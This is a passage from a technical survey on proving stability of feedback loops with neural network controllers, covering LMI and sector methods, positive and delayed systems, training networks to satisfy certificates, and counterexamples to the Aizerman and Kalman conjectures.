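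### Regions, uncertainty and delay

To certify a network that stabilizes an unstable plant, both edges of the sector must be negative. This requires a bound that keeps track of signs and, for most networks, a limited range of inputs. Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and Siami (2025), in *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems*, carry two matrices through the network, one for a lower and one for an upper linear bound in y. At each weight matrix, positive weights keep the lower and upper bounds in place and negative weights swap them. At each activation, the interval of the neuron's input determines the slopes. The method keeps track of signs only for neurons whose input has the same sign over the whole range, and uses absolute values for the others.

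In their example, the plant has A with rows (−7, 5) and (6, 1), B = (1, 2) and C = (1, 1), and its unstable eigenvalue is about 3.8. A linear feedback u = ky makes the loop positive for k ≥ −3 and stable for k < −37/29 ≈ −1.276, so any network inside the sector [−3, −1.276] stabilizes the plant. They trained a network to imitate a PID controller, the standard industrial controller that combines the error with its integral and derivative. The network's computed sector stayed within these limits for outputs y up to 12.2.

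Trajectories must not leave this range on their way to zero. Here the vector v has entries in the ratio 0.42 to 1, and since $v^\top x$ never rises, the output $y = x_1 + x_2$ can grow by a factor of at most 1/0.42. Trajectories from non-negative starting states with $x_1 + x_2 \le 5.12$ therefore stay within the range. The calculation took half a millisecond, compared with 1.03 seconds for the LMI method, which also gave a smaller region. A third estimate, the ellipse $x^\top Px \le 32$, is by far the largest. But Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues checked the decrease of V only at sampled points on the boundaries of such ellipses, so this estimate is numerical evidence, not a certificate.

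Positivity also gives simple answers for uncertain plants. In a positive loop the upper end of the sector is always the worst case, so it also determines how large a perturbation the loop can tolerate. Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Stability Analysis of Positive Lur'e System with Neural Network Feedback*, perturb the plant matrix to A + DΔE, where D and E have no negative entries, and prove stability for every Δ of norm below

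$$\frac{1}{\|E(A + B\Sigma_2C)^{-1}D\|}.$$

They report a limit of 2.04 for a three-state plant and a network in the sector ±0.91, while simulated trajectories first diverged at 3.15. However, the theorem does not apply to the example as printed, because it requires the upper matrix to be Hurwitz. That matrix is Hurwitz only if 0.91 times the plant's steady-state gain from input to output is below 1. The gain computed from the printed matrices is 1.40, which makes the product 1.28.

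*Delay Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* adds delays. Part of the plant's own dynamics and the control signal now both act after a time τ,

$$x' = A_0x + A_1x(t-\tau) + B\pi(Cx(t-\tau)).$$

The conditions are that $A_0$ is Metzler, that $A_1 + B\Sigma_1C$ has no negative entries, and that $A_0 + A_1 + B\Sigma_2C$ is Hurwitz. The length of the delay does not appear. With $M = A_1 + B\Sigma_2C$, the function

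$$V = v^\top x + \int_{t-\tau}^t v^\top Mx(s)\,ds$$

has a derivative of at most $v^\top(A_0 + M)x$, because the integral replaces the delayed state with the current one.

The test case is an unstable three-state plant whose entries are known only to within intervals of width 0.5. The network again imitates a PID controller and lies in the sector [−3, −2.44] for outputs between 0 and 4.5. At the worst corner of the intervals, every row of the upper matrix sums to −0.32, and a Metzler matrix with negative row sums is Hurwitz. The check took about 55 microseconds. The baseline from *Delay Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks*, an LMI with filters for the delay and the uncertainty, took 2.22 seconds for a delay of 0.07 seconds and found no certificate for a delay of 0.7 seconds. The stability result is regional because the sector holds only for outputs up to 4.5, although the theorem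 for delay and uncertainty together is worded as global.

The guarantee holds for every delay, but its conditions are restrictive. If only the control signal is delayed, $A_1$ is zero and the second condition requires $B\Sigma_1C$ to have no negative entries, which rules out negative feedback. In the example, the feedback only cancels a positive coupling in the plant that has the same delay. The theorem cannot cover delayed feedback that has to stabilize an unstable plant, since no controller can do this for arbitrarily long delays.

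### Plants known only roughly, or only through data

Most mechanical systems do not meet the positivity requirement. *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) extends the ellipsoid method to general linear plants $x^+ = A_px + B_pu$ in which each entry of $A_p$ and $B_p$ may lie anywhere in a known interval. The original LMI is quadratic in these matrices. A standard rewriting as a larger matrix inequality makes it linear in them, so if it holds at every corner of the box of possible plants, it holds everywhere inside.

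With n states and m inputs there can be $2^{n(n+m)}$ corners, which is 64 for two states and one input, and $2^{96}$ for eight states and four inputs. To avoid listing them, Zhang and Xu derive three alternative conditions, each a single LMI that bounds the effect of the uncertainty. They prove that the three always succeed or fail together, so the one that takes the least computation can replace the other two. They test the method on a chain of carts joined by springs and dampers, with stiffness and damping uncertain by 5 percent. The controllers imitate a model predictive controller, which plans ahead by solving an optimization problem at every step.

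| Carts | States | Neurons | All corners (s) | Cheapest single LMI (s) | Volume of region: corners / single LMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 × 8 | 0.103 | 0.098 | 0.531 / 0.531 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 × 8 | 2.153 | 0.142 | 288.9 / 288.2 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 × 16 | 673.4 | 0.169 | 2051 / 2036 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 × 16 | more than 3 hours | 0.320 | – / 22473 |

Avoiding the corners reduced the region's volume by less than 1 percent. Zhang and Xu also reused the pendulum controller of Yin and colleagues on a linearized pendulum whose length was uncertain by 1 cm. The certified region had an area of 1.560 with the single LMI and 1.561 with the corners.

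If there is no model of the plant, measurements can replace it. Zhang, Coulson and Xu, in *Data-driven Stability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (2026), assume a linear plant with unknown matrices and a known network. They record n + m time steps, which is three for the pendulum. The recorded states and inputs form the matrices $X_-$ and $U_-$, and the successor states form $X_+$, so that $X_+ = A_pX_- + B_pU_-$. If stacking $X_-$ on $U_-$ gives an invertible matrix, a change of variables turns the LMI for the known plant into one that contains only recorded data. Without noise, this only saves the step of computing $A_p$ and $B_p$, because the same data determine them exactly.

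With noise, many plants are consistent with the data, and the version for noisy data certifies all of them at once. On the linearized pendulum with the same controller, the certified area was 1.7601 for exact data and 1.4165, about 20 percent less, when the noise over the three samples together was no larger than about 0.0007 in any direction. That is a large loss for so little noise, though three samples is also very little data.

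The condition on the data may be hard to meet. A network that is nearly linear around the equilibrium produces inputs close to $Kx$ for some matrix $K$, so the rows of $U_-$ are almost linear combinations of the rows of $X_-$. Zhang and colleagues note that data from the running loop may fail the condition, but that an experimenter who is free to choose the inputs can always satisfy it.

### Polynomial certificates

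The methods so far search for a V that is quadratic or linear in the state, and their plants are linear apart from functions that fit in a sector. Polynomials allow a more general search. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025) builds on a procedure that accepts any discrete-time plant with polynomial dynamics. Polynomial equations and inequalities describe the plant and every neuron over two consecutive steps, and V may depend on the neuron outputs as well as on the state. The solver searches for a V whose decrease can be written as a sum of squares plus non-negative multiples of the known inequalities. This is the S-procedure with polynomial multipliers instead of constants. The certificate can be global or regional, depending on where the inequalities hold.

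ReLU and saturation have exact polynomial descriptions. Tanh does not, because it satisfies no polynomial equation. It is usually described by the sector [0, 1] and the bounds ±1, which also admit the zero function and many others. Detailleur and colleagues propose two new activations that behave like tanh and softplus but have exact polynomial descriptions. Using them in a controller already trained with tanh means replacing its activation, so the certificate applies to the modified controller, not the original. Detailleur and colleagues also extend the procedure to recurrent equilibrium networks, a class that includes LSTM and convolutional networks, and replace an indirect method of enlarging the certified region with a sequence of problems that optimize the region directly.

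Deciding stability is NP-hard in general even for a loop with a single neuron, so some computational burden is unavoidable. In this formulation the variables are the states, neuron outputs and control inputs at both steps. The pendulum controller has two states, 64 neurons and one input, which makes 134 variables. A certificate made of quadratic polynomials needs a matrix with 135 rows, which is routine, but one of degree four needs 9,180 rows. Solvers exploit sparsity to reduce the computation, but the degree still affects it far more here than the number of layers does.

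### Learned Lyapunov functions

Another way to find a non-quadratic V is to train a second network to serve as V. Training penalizes V at sampled states where it is not positive or does not decrease. A verification program then tries to prove both properties over a bounded region by dividing it into cells and bounding V and its change on each one. If a cell fails, the program either finds a counterexample or divides the cell further. If every cell passes, the largest level set of V that fits inside the region is a certified part of the region of attraction.

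Because a verifier needs only bounds on the dynamics, the plant can contain products, sines and friction terms that no narrow sector would capture, and the certified region can have any shape. The LMI methods must fit every nonlinearity into a sector and can certify only ellipsoids, but they need no training and don't divide the region into cells. With 100 cells per axis, a region has 10⁴ cells for two states, 10⁸ for four and 10¹⁶ for eight. Verifiers avoid many of these cells by dividing the region only where necessary, but the number still grows with the number of states. Zhang and Xu solved a single LMI for eight states in a third of a second.

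Verification also fails close to the equilibrium. For $x' = x - 2\tanh(x)$ with V = x², the derivative of V at x = 0.001 is about −2 × 10⁻⁶, and a verifier whose bounds are off by 10⁻⁵ cannot confirm that it is negative. Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues point to the cause when they compare their sectors with CROWN, a widely used method for bounding networks. CROWN's linear bounds contain constant offsets, so they do not vanish at the origin as sector bounds do. The usual remedy is to exclude a small ball around the equilibrium from verification and cover it with a quadratic V from a local analysis, which again uses the LMI. Neither the verifier nor the local analysis proves anything outside its own region. A global certificate requires the inequalities to hold for all inputs, and finitely many bounded cells cannot cover the whole space.

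### Where the Persidskii conditions are missing

None of the trained controllers in the works discussed here was certified with a Persidskii condition. Efimov and Aleksandrov certified a controller, but they computed its gains from LMIs instead of training it. The other applications are observers, models of physical systems and recurrent networks without a plant. The pendulum and car controllers have two hidden layers, so they cannot be written in the generalized Persidskii form. Even with a single hidden layer and one actuator, the condition would require every neuron to provide negative feedback by itself. For 32 neurons with random signs, the probability of this is one in 2³², or about one in four billion. The test closest to a Persidskii condition is the whole-network test of 2024, which uses the function $v^\top|x|$. Efimov and Aleksandrov's linear program is based on the same function.

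The table collects the certificates. "Global" means every starting state.

| Method | Plant | Network | Global or regional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local sectors and quadratic V | pendulum with sine and saturation, 2 states | 2 × 32 tanh | regional |
| The same with off-by-one constraints | car with uncertain actuator, 4 states | 2 × 32 tanh | regional |
| Symmetric sector for the whole network | positive, stable by itself, 2 states | tanh, layers of 10, 15, 15 and 1 | global |
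| Signed local sector for the whole network | positive in closed loop, unstable by itself, 2 states | size not given | regional, non-negative states |
| The same with delay and intervals | positive in closed loop, unstable by itself, 3 states | size not given | regional, non-negative states |
| Single LMI for interval matrices | linear, up to 8 states | 2 × 16 tanh (2 × 32 for the pendulum) | regional |
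| LMI from recorded data | unknown linear plant, 2 states | 2 × 32 tanh | regional |
| Polynomial search | polynomial dynamics | feedforward or recurrent equilibrium network | either |
| Learned V with a verifier | general nonlinear, few states | whatever the verifier can bound | regional |

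## Training a network so that it passes

All the certificates for trained controllers were computed after training. If a controller fails such a test, the solver does not show which weights to change, so it would be better to train the controller to pass.

### Why the problem stops being convex

Take the plant $x' = A_px + B_pu$ with a controller that has one hidden layer, $u = W_{out}\,\varphi(W_{in}x)$, and activations in the sector [0, 1]. The quadratic test asks for a positive definite P and a positive diagonal T with

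$$\begin{pmatrix} A_p^\top P + PA_p & PB_pW_{out} + W_{in}^\top T \\ \cdot & -2T \end{pmatrix} \prec 0.$$

With the weights fixed, every entry is linear in P and T, so the condition is an LMI. If training also changes the weights, the condition contains products of P with $W_{out}$ and of T with $W_{in}$, so it is no longer linear in the unknowns.

The set of weights that pass is not convex either. Take the plant $x' = -x + u$ with $u = W\tanh(x)$. If W has rows (0, 4) and (0, 0), the second state decays by itself and drives the first, and a P that weights the two states unequally certifies the loop. The transpose of W passes for the same reason. The average of the two matrices has rows (0, 2) and (2, 0), so the neurons excite each other. The loop then has equilibria at ±(1.915, 1.915) as well as at the origin, so no valid global test can pass it.

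### A change of variables

Multiply the matrix above on both sides by the block-diagonal matrix with blocks $S = P^{-1}$ and $U = T^{-1}$. This preserves negative definiteness and gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} A_pS + SA_p^\top & B_pY_{out} + Y_{in}^\top \\ \cdot & -2U \end{pmatrix} \prec 0, \qquad Y_{out} = W_{out}U, \quad Y_{in} = W_{in}S.$$

The condition is linear in S, U, $Y_{out}$ and $Y_{in}$, so it is an LMI again. A solver finds these four matrices, and the weights follow as $W_{out} = Y_{out}U^{-1}$ and $W_{in} = Y_{in}S^{-1}$. For deeper networks, the weights between layers appear as DU. Because U is diagonal, DU has zeros wherever D does, so the network keeps its layer structure. A linear term Kx in the controller adds $B_pJ$ and its transpose to the top left block, with J = KS.

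This does not make training convex. If the plant is stable, $Y_{out} = 0$ and $Y_{in} = 0$ satisfy the LMI, which gives a controller that does nothing. Training therefore also needs an objective that rewards good control, and the usual objectives are complicated functions of the weights, with or without the substitution. The substitution also fails for sharper tests, because the integral terms of the Lur'e–Postnikov function introduce the product $\Lambda W_{in}B_pW_{out}$, which contains both sets of weights. Methods that train with an LMI therefore mostly use a quadratic V, although for the two-neuron loop this restricts the feedback strength to |w| < 2.

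### Solving for the gains

If the controller is a linear gain, the solver can compute it directly, and no training is needed. The neural network may then be the model of the plant. La Bella, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems*, assume that an engineer has fitted the recurrent model

$$x^+ = A_\circ x + B_uu + B_\sigma\sigma(C_\circ x + D_uu)$$

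to measurements from the plant. Each σ is a sigmoid that never decreases, has slope 1 at zero and slopes of at most 1 elsewhere, and stays between −1 and 1. The class includes echo state networks, whose internal weights stay random while training fits only the output weights.

With u = Kx, they first apply the sector [0, 1]. Like the earlier sector tests, this global LMI requires the loop to be stable with σ = 0. A loop with an integrator, which controllers use to remove steady-state error, cannot meet this requirement for any choice of gains, because σ = 0 makes the model's output zero and the integrator's state then stays constant.

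Their two regional conditions avoid this requirement. One compares σ with the saturation function. The difference between saturation and tanh lies in the sector [0, 0.2384], and saturation itself satisfies a sharper inequality in a region that the solver can choose. This leads to a single LMI. The other condition uses

$$y\,\bigl(\sigma(y) - h(y - \sigma(y))\bigr) \ge 0 \quad\text{for } |y| \le \bar y(h),$$

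which is the local sector [h/(1 + h), 1] written differently. For tanh and h = 1 the lower edge is 1/2 and $\bar y$ is the familiar 1.915. An algorithm finds the smallest h for which the LMI has a solution, raises it in steps, and keeps the largest certified ellipsoid. If the linearized loop is stable, a large enough h always works, so every gain that stabilizes the linearization receives some certified region.

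The substitution J = KS makes K an unknown, so the LMI can be used for design. La Bella and colleagues combine the LMI with a bound δ on the H₂ norm of the linearized loop. This norm measures how strongly random disturbances affect a weighted combination of output error, integrator state and control effort. They then trade off δ against the radius of the largest ball inside the certified ellipsoid.

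The design was tested on a simulated process that neutralizes acid by adjusting the flow of an alkaline solution. An echo state network with three states, trained on 70 percent of 30,000 samples taken 25 seconds apart, reached a fit of 73 percent on the rest. With the integrator in the loop, the global condition had no solution, as the theory predicts. Both regional designs worked. For values of the bound δ between 5 and 20, tighter bounds gave smoother responses with less overshoot but a smaller certified region. The design based on saturation gave the larger region but ran into numerical problems with more than three network states. The other could be solved at every size tested, from 3 to 50 states.

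The certificate applies to the fitted network, which has a 73 percent fit to the actual process, and the LMI does not account for the remaining error. The certificate also holds only for the equilibrium at zero reference. A different reference moves the equilibrium, and the regional sectors would have to be recomputed there.

In *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops*, Shah and Cortés (2025) design a controller for a plant model that contains fixed networks and products of states and inputs. They treat the products as uncertain matrices that the controller can measure while it runs, and they solve the LMIs offline. The controller is more flexible than a linear gain, but the guarantee is again local.

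### When the state cannot be measured

The states of a fitted network are usually not physical quantities, so sensors can't measure them. Feeding back the measurement y = Cx with u = Ky does not fit the substitution, because the solver would return a matrix J = KCS, from which K generally cannot be recovered. The alternative is an observer, a copy of the model that is corrected with the measurements as it runs.

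Gokhale and colleagues design controllers and observers for plants modelled as firing-rate networks, $x' = -x + \Psi(Wx + Bu)$. The controller gain K changes the weights to W + BK, and the observer with gain L is itself a firing-rate network with weights W − LC. Each design requires solving one LMI for contraction, with the substitution Y = KX for the controller, where X is the inverse of P, and M = QL for the observer.

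The one-neuron plant $x' = -x + \tanh(2x + u)$ has three equilibria when $u = 0$, and the origin is unstable. The feedback $u = Kx$ with $K = -1.5$ reduces the weight from 2 to 0.5, so the closed loop contracts at rate 0.5 from every starting state. The earlier obstacle to global stabilization does not arise because the input enters inside the activation, and the $-x$ term outside it makes the state decay without control.

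The separation result of the same paper bounds what the observer's initial error can do:

$$\|x(t) - x_*\| \le \|x(0) - x_*\|e^{-c_Kt} + \ell\,\|e(0)\|\,\frac{e^{-c_Ot} - e^{-c_Kt}}{c_K - c_O},$$

where e is the estimation error, $c_K$ and $c_O$ are the contraction rates of the controlled plant and the observer, and ℓ bounds how strongly an estimation error affects the plant through the controller. With $c_K = 0.5$, $c_O = 1$ and ℓ = 1.5, the additional term never exceeds 0.75 times the initial error.

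To track a reference, they add an integrator whose gain is small enough that the rest of the loop stays close to its equilibrium. They fit a two-tank benchmark with eight tanh neurons, and in simulation the loop followed a reference that changed in steps. The LMI for the integrator's gain assumes that every slope of the activation is at least some δ > 0. Tanh satisfies this only on a bounded range of inputs, so the tracking guarantee in this example is regional, while the LMIs for the controller and the observer hold for tanh globally.

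### Constraints and penalties during training

When the controller is a network with a task to learn, training has to account for the LMI. This is easy if the learning problem is already convex. *Physics-informed structured learning of a class of recurrent neural networks* (2026) fits recurrent models by solving a convex problem and adds an LMI on the weights as a constraint, so the trained model satisfies it. If the plant consists of several units, the method can impose stability on each submodel and on the whole model.

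Most training problems are not convex, and one approach is to split them into parts. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) trains a network to copy an expert controller. It treats the weights N, the inverse Lyapunov and multiplier matrices Q, and their product L as separate unknowns. The LMI involves Q and L, the imitation error involves N, and a penalty pulls NQ towards L. The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) updates one group of unknowns at a time. The network has no guarantee until NQ equals L, because until then the LMI and the network use different weights. Rounding or stopping early can leave a gap between NQ and L, so the safe procedure is to solve the ordinary LMI again with the final weights fixed.

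Another way is to project the weights back onto a set that satisfies an LMI after each training step. Gu and colleagues developed this method in 2022 for recurrent controllers. *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (2026) adds an earlier stage that trains the network to make V decrease at sampled states. This gives the projection a better starting point, but it doesn't prove anything by itself.

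The method that takes the least computation checks for a certificate only after training. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) trains the network by simulation, then solves the LMI with the weights fixed. If that fails, it retrains with a penalty, changes the architecture or restarts from a certified linear controller. The paper treats results from a controller without a certificate as simulation evidence only. It applies the same standard to input limits, accepting a saturation built into the network's output as proof that the commands respect the limits everywhere, but not clipping at sampled states.

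*LMI-Net* (2026) tests how reliably a penalty produces valid certificates. Its network receives a plant and predicts a feedback gain and an ellipsoid that should certify it. The baseline penalizes violations of the LMI during training. On plants more unstable than those in the training set, 79.2 percent of the baseline's predictions violated the LMI, and 56.7 percent gave an unstable loop. An unstable loop always violates the LMI, so the remaining 22.5 percent had a stabilizing gain but an invalid certificate. LMI-Net replaces the penalty with a final layer that iteratively projects each prediction towards the set of solutions. With 1,000 iterations, no loop was unstable on either set of plants. On the training set, eliminating violations of the LMI required 3,000 iterations, which still took less than a third of the time of a general-purpose solver.

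Shah and Cortés warn that adding constraints to reinforcement learning can slow it down and limit what the network can represent. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021) note in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* that methods that must satisfy an LMI at every training step have been limited to fairly small networks.

### Weights that pass by construction

The third approach writes the weights as a function of free parameters such that every choice of parameters satisfies the LMI. Gokhale and colleagues derive such a formula for firing-rate networks with slopes in [0, 1]. Their contraction LMI for rate c is equivalent to

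$$(P + W^\top Q)\,Q^{-1}(P + QW) \preceq 4(1-c)P,$$

where Q is the diagonal matrix of multipliers. The left side is $Z^\top Z$ with $Z = Q^{-1/2}(P + QW)$. The inequality holds exactly when $Z = 2\sqrt{1-c}\;R\,P^{1/2}$ for some matrix R of norm at most 1, and solving for W gives

$$W = 2\sqrt{1-c}\;Q^{-1/2}RP^{1/2} - Q^{-1}P.$$

The remaining conditions are easy to build in. Writing the diagonal entries of Q as exponentials keeps them positive, and $Y^\top Y + \varepsilon I$ is positive definite for any matrix Y when $\varepsilon > 0$. For any matrix X, $R = X(I + X^\top X)^{-1/2}$ has norm below 1. Ordinary gradient descent can then update X, Y and the exponents without constraints.

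For a single neuron, the formula is $W = 2\sqrt{1-c}\;rp - p^2$, with |r| ≤ 1 and p > 0. It produces every number up to 1 − c and none above, and 1 − c is the exact limit on W for the loop $x' = -x + \Psi(Wx)$ to contract at rate c. For n neurons, it uses 2n² + n parameters to describe n² weights, so 64 neurons take 8,256 parameters for 4,096 weights.

The parametrization cannot produce some good networks, such as the two-neuron loop with w = 4, which is globally stable with tanh. The paper's experiments, which concern image classification, make it hard to tell how much this affects performance in practice. The model reached 99.33 percent accuracy on MNIST with 89,000 parameters, compared with 99.1 percent for an earlier model with guaranteed equilibria and 84,000 parameters. On CIFAR-10 it reached 78.27 percent with 134,000 parameters, compared with 74.0 percent for the earlier model with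 172,000. But its weights also depend on the input image, unlike the earlier model's, and the comparison includes no unconstrained network.

Recurrent equilibrium networks, or RENs, apply the same idea to discrete-time models with inputs and outputs. A REN has a linear state update and a layer of neurons that may feed one another,

$$x^+ = Ax + B_1w + B_2u + b_x, \qquad w = \varphi(D_{11}w + C_1x + D_{12}u + b_v).$$

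Revay and colleagues construct a smooth map from an unrestricted parameter vector to the weights of a REN. Every REN it produces is contracting and, if required, has a prescribed bound on how strongly its output responds to changes in its input. The class contains all stable linear systems and all deep feedforward networks. They report that RENs whose $D_{11}$ has nonzero entries only below its diagonal, as in a feedforward network, often perform about as well as general RENs.

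The guarantee holds throughout training, starting from the random initial weights. However, it covers only the network by itself, and two contracting systems can form an unstable feedback loop. For example, the plant $x' = -x + u$ and the controller $z' = -z + 2x$, $u = 2z$ are both contracting, but the closed loop has an eigenvalue of +1. The parametrization works because all the matrices in the LMI are free, whereas in a closed loop the plant's matrices are fixed.

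Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *React to Surprises*, avoid this problem with the Youla parameterization, which expresses stabilizing controllers in terms of one that is already known. The engineer first designs a base controller and an observer. The trained network receives only the difference between the measurement and the observer's prediction, and adds a correction to the base controller's command. For a linear plant with disturbance d,

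$$x^+ = Ax + Bu + d, \qquad \hat x^+ = A\hat x + Bu + L(y - C\hat x),$$

the estimation error $e = x - \hat x$ obeys $e^+ = (A - LC)e + d$. The command u cancels, so the network's output never returns to its input through the plant. Any stable network in that position leaves the loop stable, and a REN is stable for every parameter vector.

For linear plants this structure covers every stabilizing linear controller, so in principle it does not limit performance. For nonlinear plants with incomplete measurements, Barbara and colleagues show that unknown disturbances can destroy contraction of the closed loop. The loop is still contracting with respect to known inputs, and its response to the unknown ones is bounded. An inaccurate plant model also weakens the argument, because u no longer cancels exactly and the network is back in a feedback loop. A bound on the network's sensitivity can keep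 that loop stable if the model error is small enough.

The experiments include rewards that do not encourage stability, short training runs and uncertain plants. Under these conditions, little in training pushes an unconstrained network toward a stable policy. The plant must already be stabilized, and training then improves the loop's performance.

### ControlSynth and the Persidskii conditions

The main use of generalized Persidskii conditions in deep learning is the ControlSynth neural ODE of Mei and colleagues. A neural ODE is a differential equation whose right side is a neural network, trained to reproduce the behaviour of a physical system. ControlSynth has the generalized Persidskii form, $A_0x$ plus terms $A_jf_j(W_jx)$, with an added input term g(u), where g is another network. Because u is an external input and not feedback from the state, the theory concerns convergence of the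 model and not stability of a controlled plant. A model converges if it has exactly one bounded solution for a given input and all its trajectories approach that solution.

The theorem makes three assumptions about the activations. First, each activation has the same sign as its argument. Second, each is continuous and strictly increasing. Third, for two states $x$ and $x + \xi$, weighted products of signals bound the squared norms of the change in the activation, $p_j = f_j(W_j(x + \xi)) - f_j(W_jx)$, and of the activation of the difference, $f_j(W_j\xi)$. For tanh, both squared norms are at most $|W_j\xi|^2$, so the third assumption holds without any test.

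The first group of LMIs uses a quadratic plus integrals of the activations to prove that the state stays bounded under a bounded input. The second group uses a similar function of ξ to prove that trajectories approach each other. This function integrates $f_j$ from zero to $W_j\xi$, which avoids the derivative term that integrating $p_j$ would add, and the third assumption then links $f_j$ and $p_j$. The first group contains the disturbance block from Efimov and Aleksandrov's LMI, so the two-neuron loop, written with a single tanh term, does not satisfy that group for any w ≠ 0.

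Mei and colleagues compared the model with other neural ODEs on three simulated systems: the Hindmarsh–Rose neuron, a chemical reaction with diffusion, and waves in shallow water. All models had the same number of parameters to within 1 percent. The table gives the mean squared prediction error, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Neuron | Reaction–diffusion | Shallow water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE | 1.551 | 0.0113 | 0.071 |
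| Augmented neural ODE | 0.745 | 0.0110 | 0.067 |
| Second-order neural ODE | 0.739 | 0.0081 | 0.065 |
| ControlSynth | 0.783 | 0.0064 | 0.041 |
| ControlSynth, convolutional g | 0.408 | 0.0056 | 0.031 |

ControlSynth predicted two of the three systems better than the other neural ODEs, and the version with convolutional layers was best on all three. These results support the architecture, especially the term g, but they provide little evidence about the stability conditions, because training minimized the prediction error with no LMI in the loss. The networks also had two or three fully connected layers of up to 2,048 units, whereas the theorem requires the argument of each activation to be linear in the state.

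Convergence may not be desirable for these systems. Water in a domain with periodic boundaries keeps its total volume, so two starting states with different volumes never converge. A convergent model can reproduce this only if its input carries information about the starting state. ControlSynth allows that, since g starts from the initial state.

In the paper's appendix, Mei and colleagues test the third assumption on trained models. They retrained the networks with softplus activations, took 500 sample pairs from each task, and used a solver to search for a positive semidefinite P with $\xi^\top P\xi \le 0$ for every pair. They report that 99.8, 99.6 and 99.4 percent of the pairs satisfied the assumption.

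Passing the test on all 500 pairs would not prove an inequality that has to hold for all states. The test also uses the wrong inequality. It contains neither the activations nor the weights, and its ξ is the model's prediction error instead of the difference between two states. Setting P = 0 satisfies it for any data, so the few failures can only come from the solver's numerical tolerance.

Softplus violates the third assumption because, at ξ = 0, the right side of the bound on $f_j(W_j\xi)$ is zero, while each softplus neuron contributes (ln 2)² ≈ 0.48 to the left side. Softplus also violates the sign condition. Subtracting ln 2 from each activation and moving the constant into g would fix both violations.

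Mei and colleagues do not report solving the LMIs for any trained model, so none of the networks in their experiments has a proof of convergence. A proof would require training a model with a single hidden layer and tanh or shifted softplus activations, then running an LMI solver once with the weights fixed.

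## What a failed test and a passed test show

A solver may find no certificate because the loop is unstable, because some other activation in the assumed class would destabilize it, or because the loop is stable for the whole class but the test is too weak to prove it. A certificate proves stability only for the equations given to the solver, which may differ from those of the loop that actually runs.

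### Working through a failure

The easiest check is to compute the eigenvalues of the loop linearized at its equilibrium. If any eigenvalue has positive real part (in discrete time, magnitude above 1), the equilibrium is unstable and no stability certificate of any kind exists. The check does not apply if a ReLU neuron sits exactly at its kink at the equilibrium, because the loop then has no linearization there.

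If the linearization is stable, solving the equilibrium equations from many initial guesses may reveal a second equilibrium, which would rule out global stability. For $x' = x - 2\tanh(x)$, this search finds equilibria at ±1.915, so the origin can only be regionally stable. Simulation can also reveal trajectories that diverge or oscillate. Simulations that start far from the equilibrium are more informative, because the stable linearization already implies that trajectories starting close enough converge.

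A test can fail because no global result is possible, which is the case when the controller's output is bounded and the plant has an exponentially growing mode. The LMI also has no solution if the assumed sector contains the zero function and the plant is unstable without control, even if the network stabilizes the plant. Changing the solver settings does not help in either case.

If neither obstacle applies, the next step is to give the solver more information about the activations, such as integral terms, off-by-one constraints, longer Zames–Falb multipliers or ReLU products. If the test then passes, the earlier test was too conservative. For example, the two-neuron loop at w = 10 fails with a quadratic V and passes once V includes the integrals. Recording the largest feedback gain that each test certifies also helps. If this gain stops rising as constraints are added, the loop may be unstable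 at higher gains, and it makes sense to look for a destabilizing activation. For ReLU, adding quadratic constraints eventually stops helping, because only ReLU and its mirror image satisfy the complete set from Vahedi Noori and colleagues. If a small problem still fails with that set, the likely cause is the form of V.

If the global test fails, the next step is to test for stability within a box around the equilibrium. This test always passes on a small enough box if the linearization is stable and the activations are smooth at their resting inputs. As the box shrinks, the sector bounds on each activation converge to its slope at the resting input, so the LMI approaches the Lyapunov inequality of the linearized loop, which has a solution. A failure on a tiny box is therefore likely due to a mistake in the model or code, or to badly scaled numbers. The proof applies only within the largest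 box that passes, but the loop may be stable well beyond it.

Retraining comes last because it changes the controller. If the retrained network passes and performs as well as the original, no further step is needed. If performance drops as training enforces the condition more strictly, the condition excludes good controllers, and the regional claim for the original network may be the better choice.

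### Why testing every linear gain is not enough

Instead of solving the LMI, an engineer might replace the activation with a linear gain k and check the eigenvalues for every k in the sector. Aizerman conjectured in 1949 that this check is sufficient for a Lur'e system with one nonlinear function φ: if the loop is stable with φ(σ) = kσ for every k between k₁ and k₂, it is globally stable for every φ with φ(σ)/σ between k₁ and k₂. Kalman's 1957 version makes the stronger assumption that the slope φ′ stays between k₁ and k₂.

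Aizerman's and Kalman's conjectures are both false in general. *Counterexamples to the Kalman Conjectures* (Kuznetsov, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2018) reports that Aizerman's conjecture holds for systems with two states, except in a special case where trajectories go to infinity. Kalman's conjecture holds for up to three states in continuous time but fails for two in discrete time. For positive systems, Aizerman's conjecture is true, and checking the ends of the sector is enough to establish stability.

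A rough calculation makes both conjectures plausible. Suppose the loop oscillates with σ close to a cos ωt, and ignore every harmonic of φ(σ) except the fundamental. φ then acts like a linear gain equal to a weighted average of φ(σ)/σ over one cycle. This average lies inside the sector, where every linear loop is stable, so the calculation predicts that the oscillation cannot persist. The argument fails because it ignores the other harmonics. *Scenario of the Birth of Hidden Attractors in the Chua Circuit* (2017) suggests that this reasoning may be why Aizerman and Kalman proposed their conjectures.

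Seiler and Carrasco (2020), in *Construction of Periodic Counterexamples to the Discrete-Time Kalman Conjecture*, use a loop small enough to check with a calculator:

$$y_{k+1} = 1.8\,y_k - 0.81\,y_{k-1} - f(y_k).$$

With f(s) = ks it is stable for every k from 0 up to 3.61. Now let f be an odd staircase function, with slopes of 0 and 1.5 only:

$$f(s) = \begin{cases} 1.5s & 0 \le s \le 0.333 \\ 0.5 & 0.333 \le s \le 0.73 \\ 0.5 + 1.5(s - 0.73) & 0.73 \le s \le 1.063 \\ 1 & s \ge 1.063 \end{cases}$$

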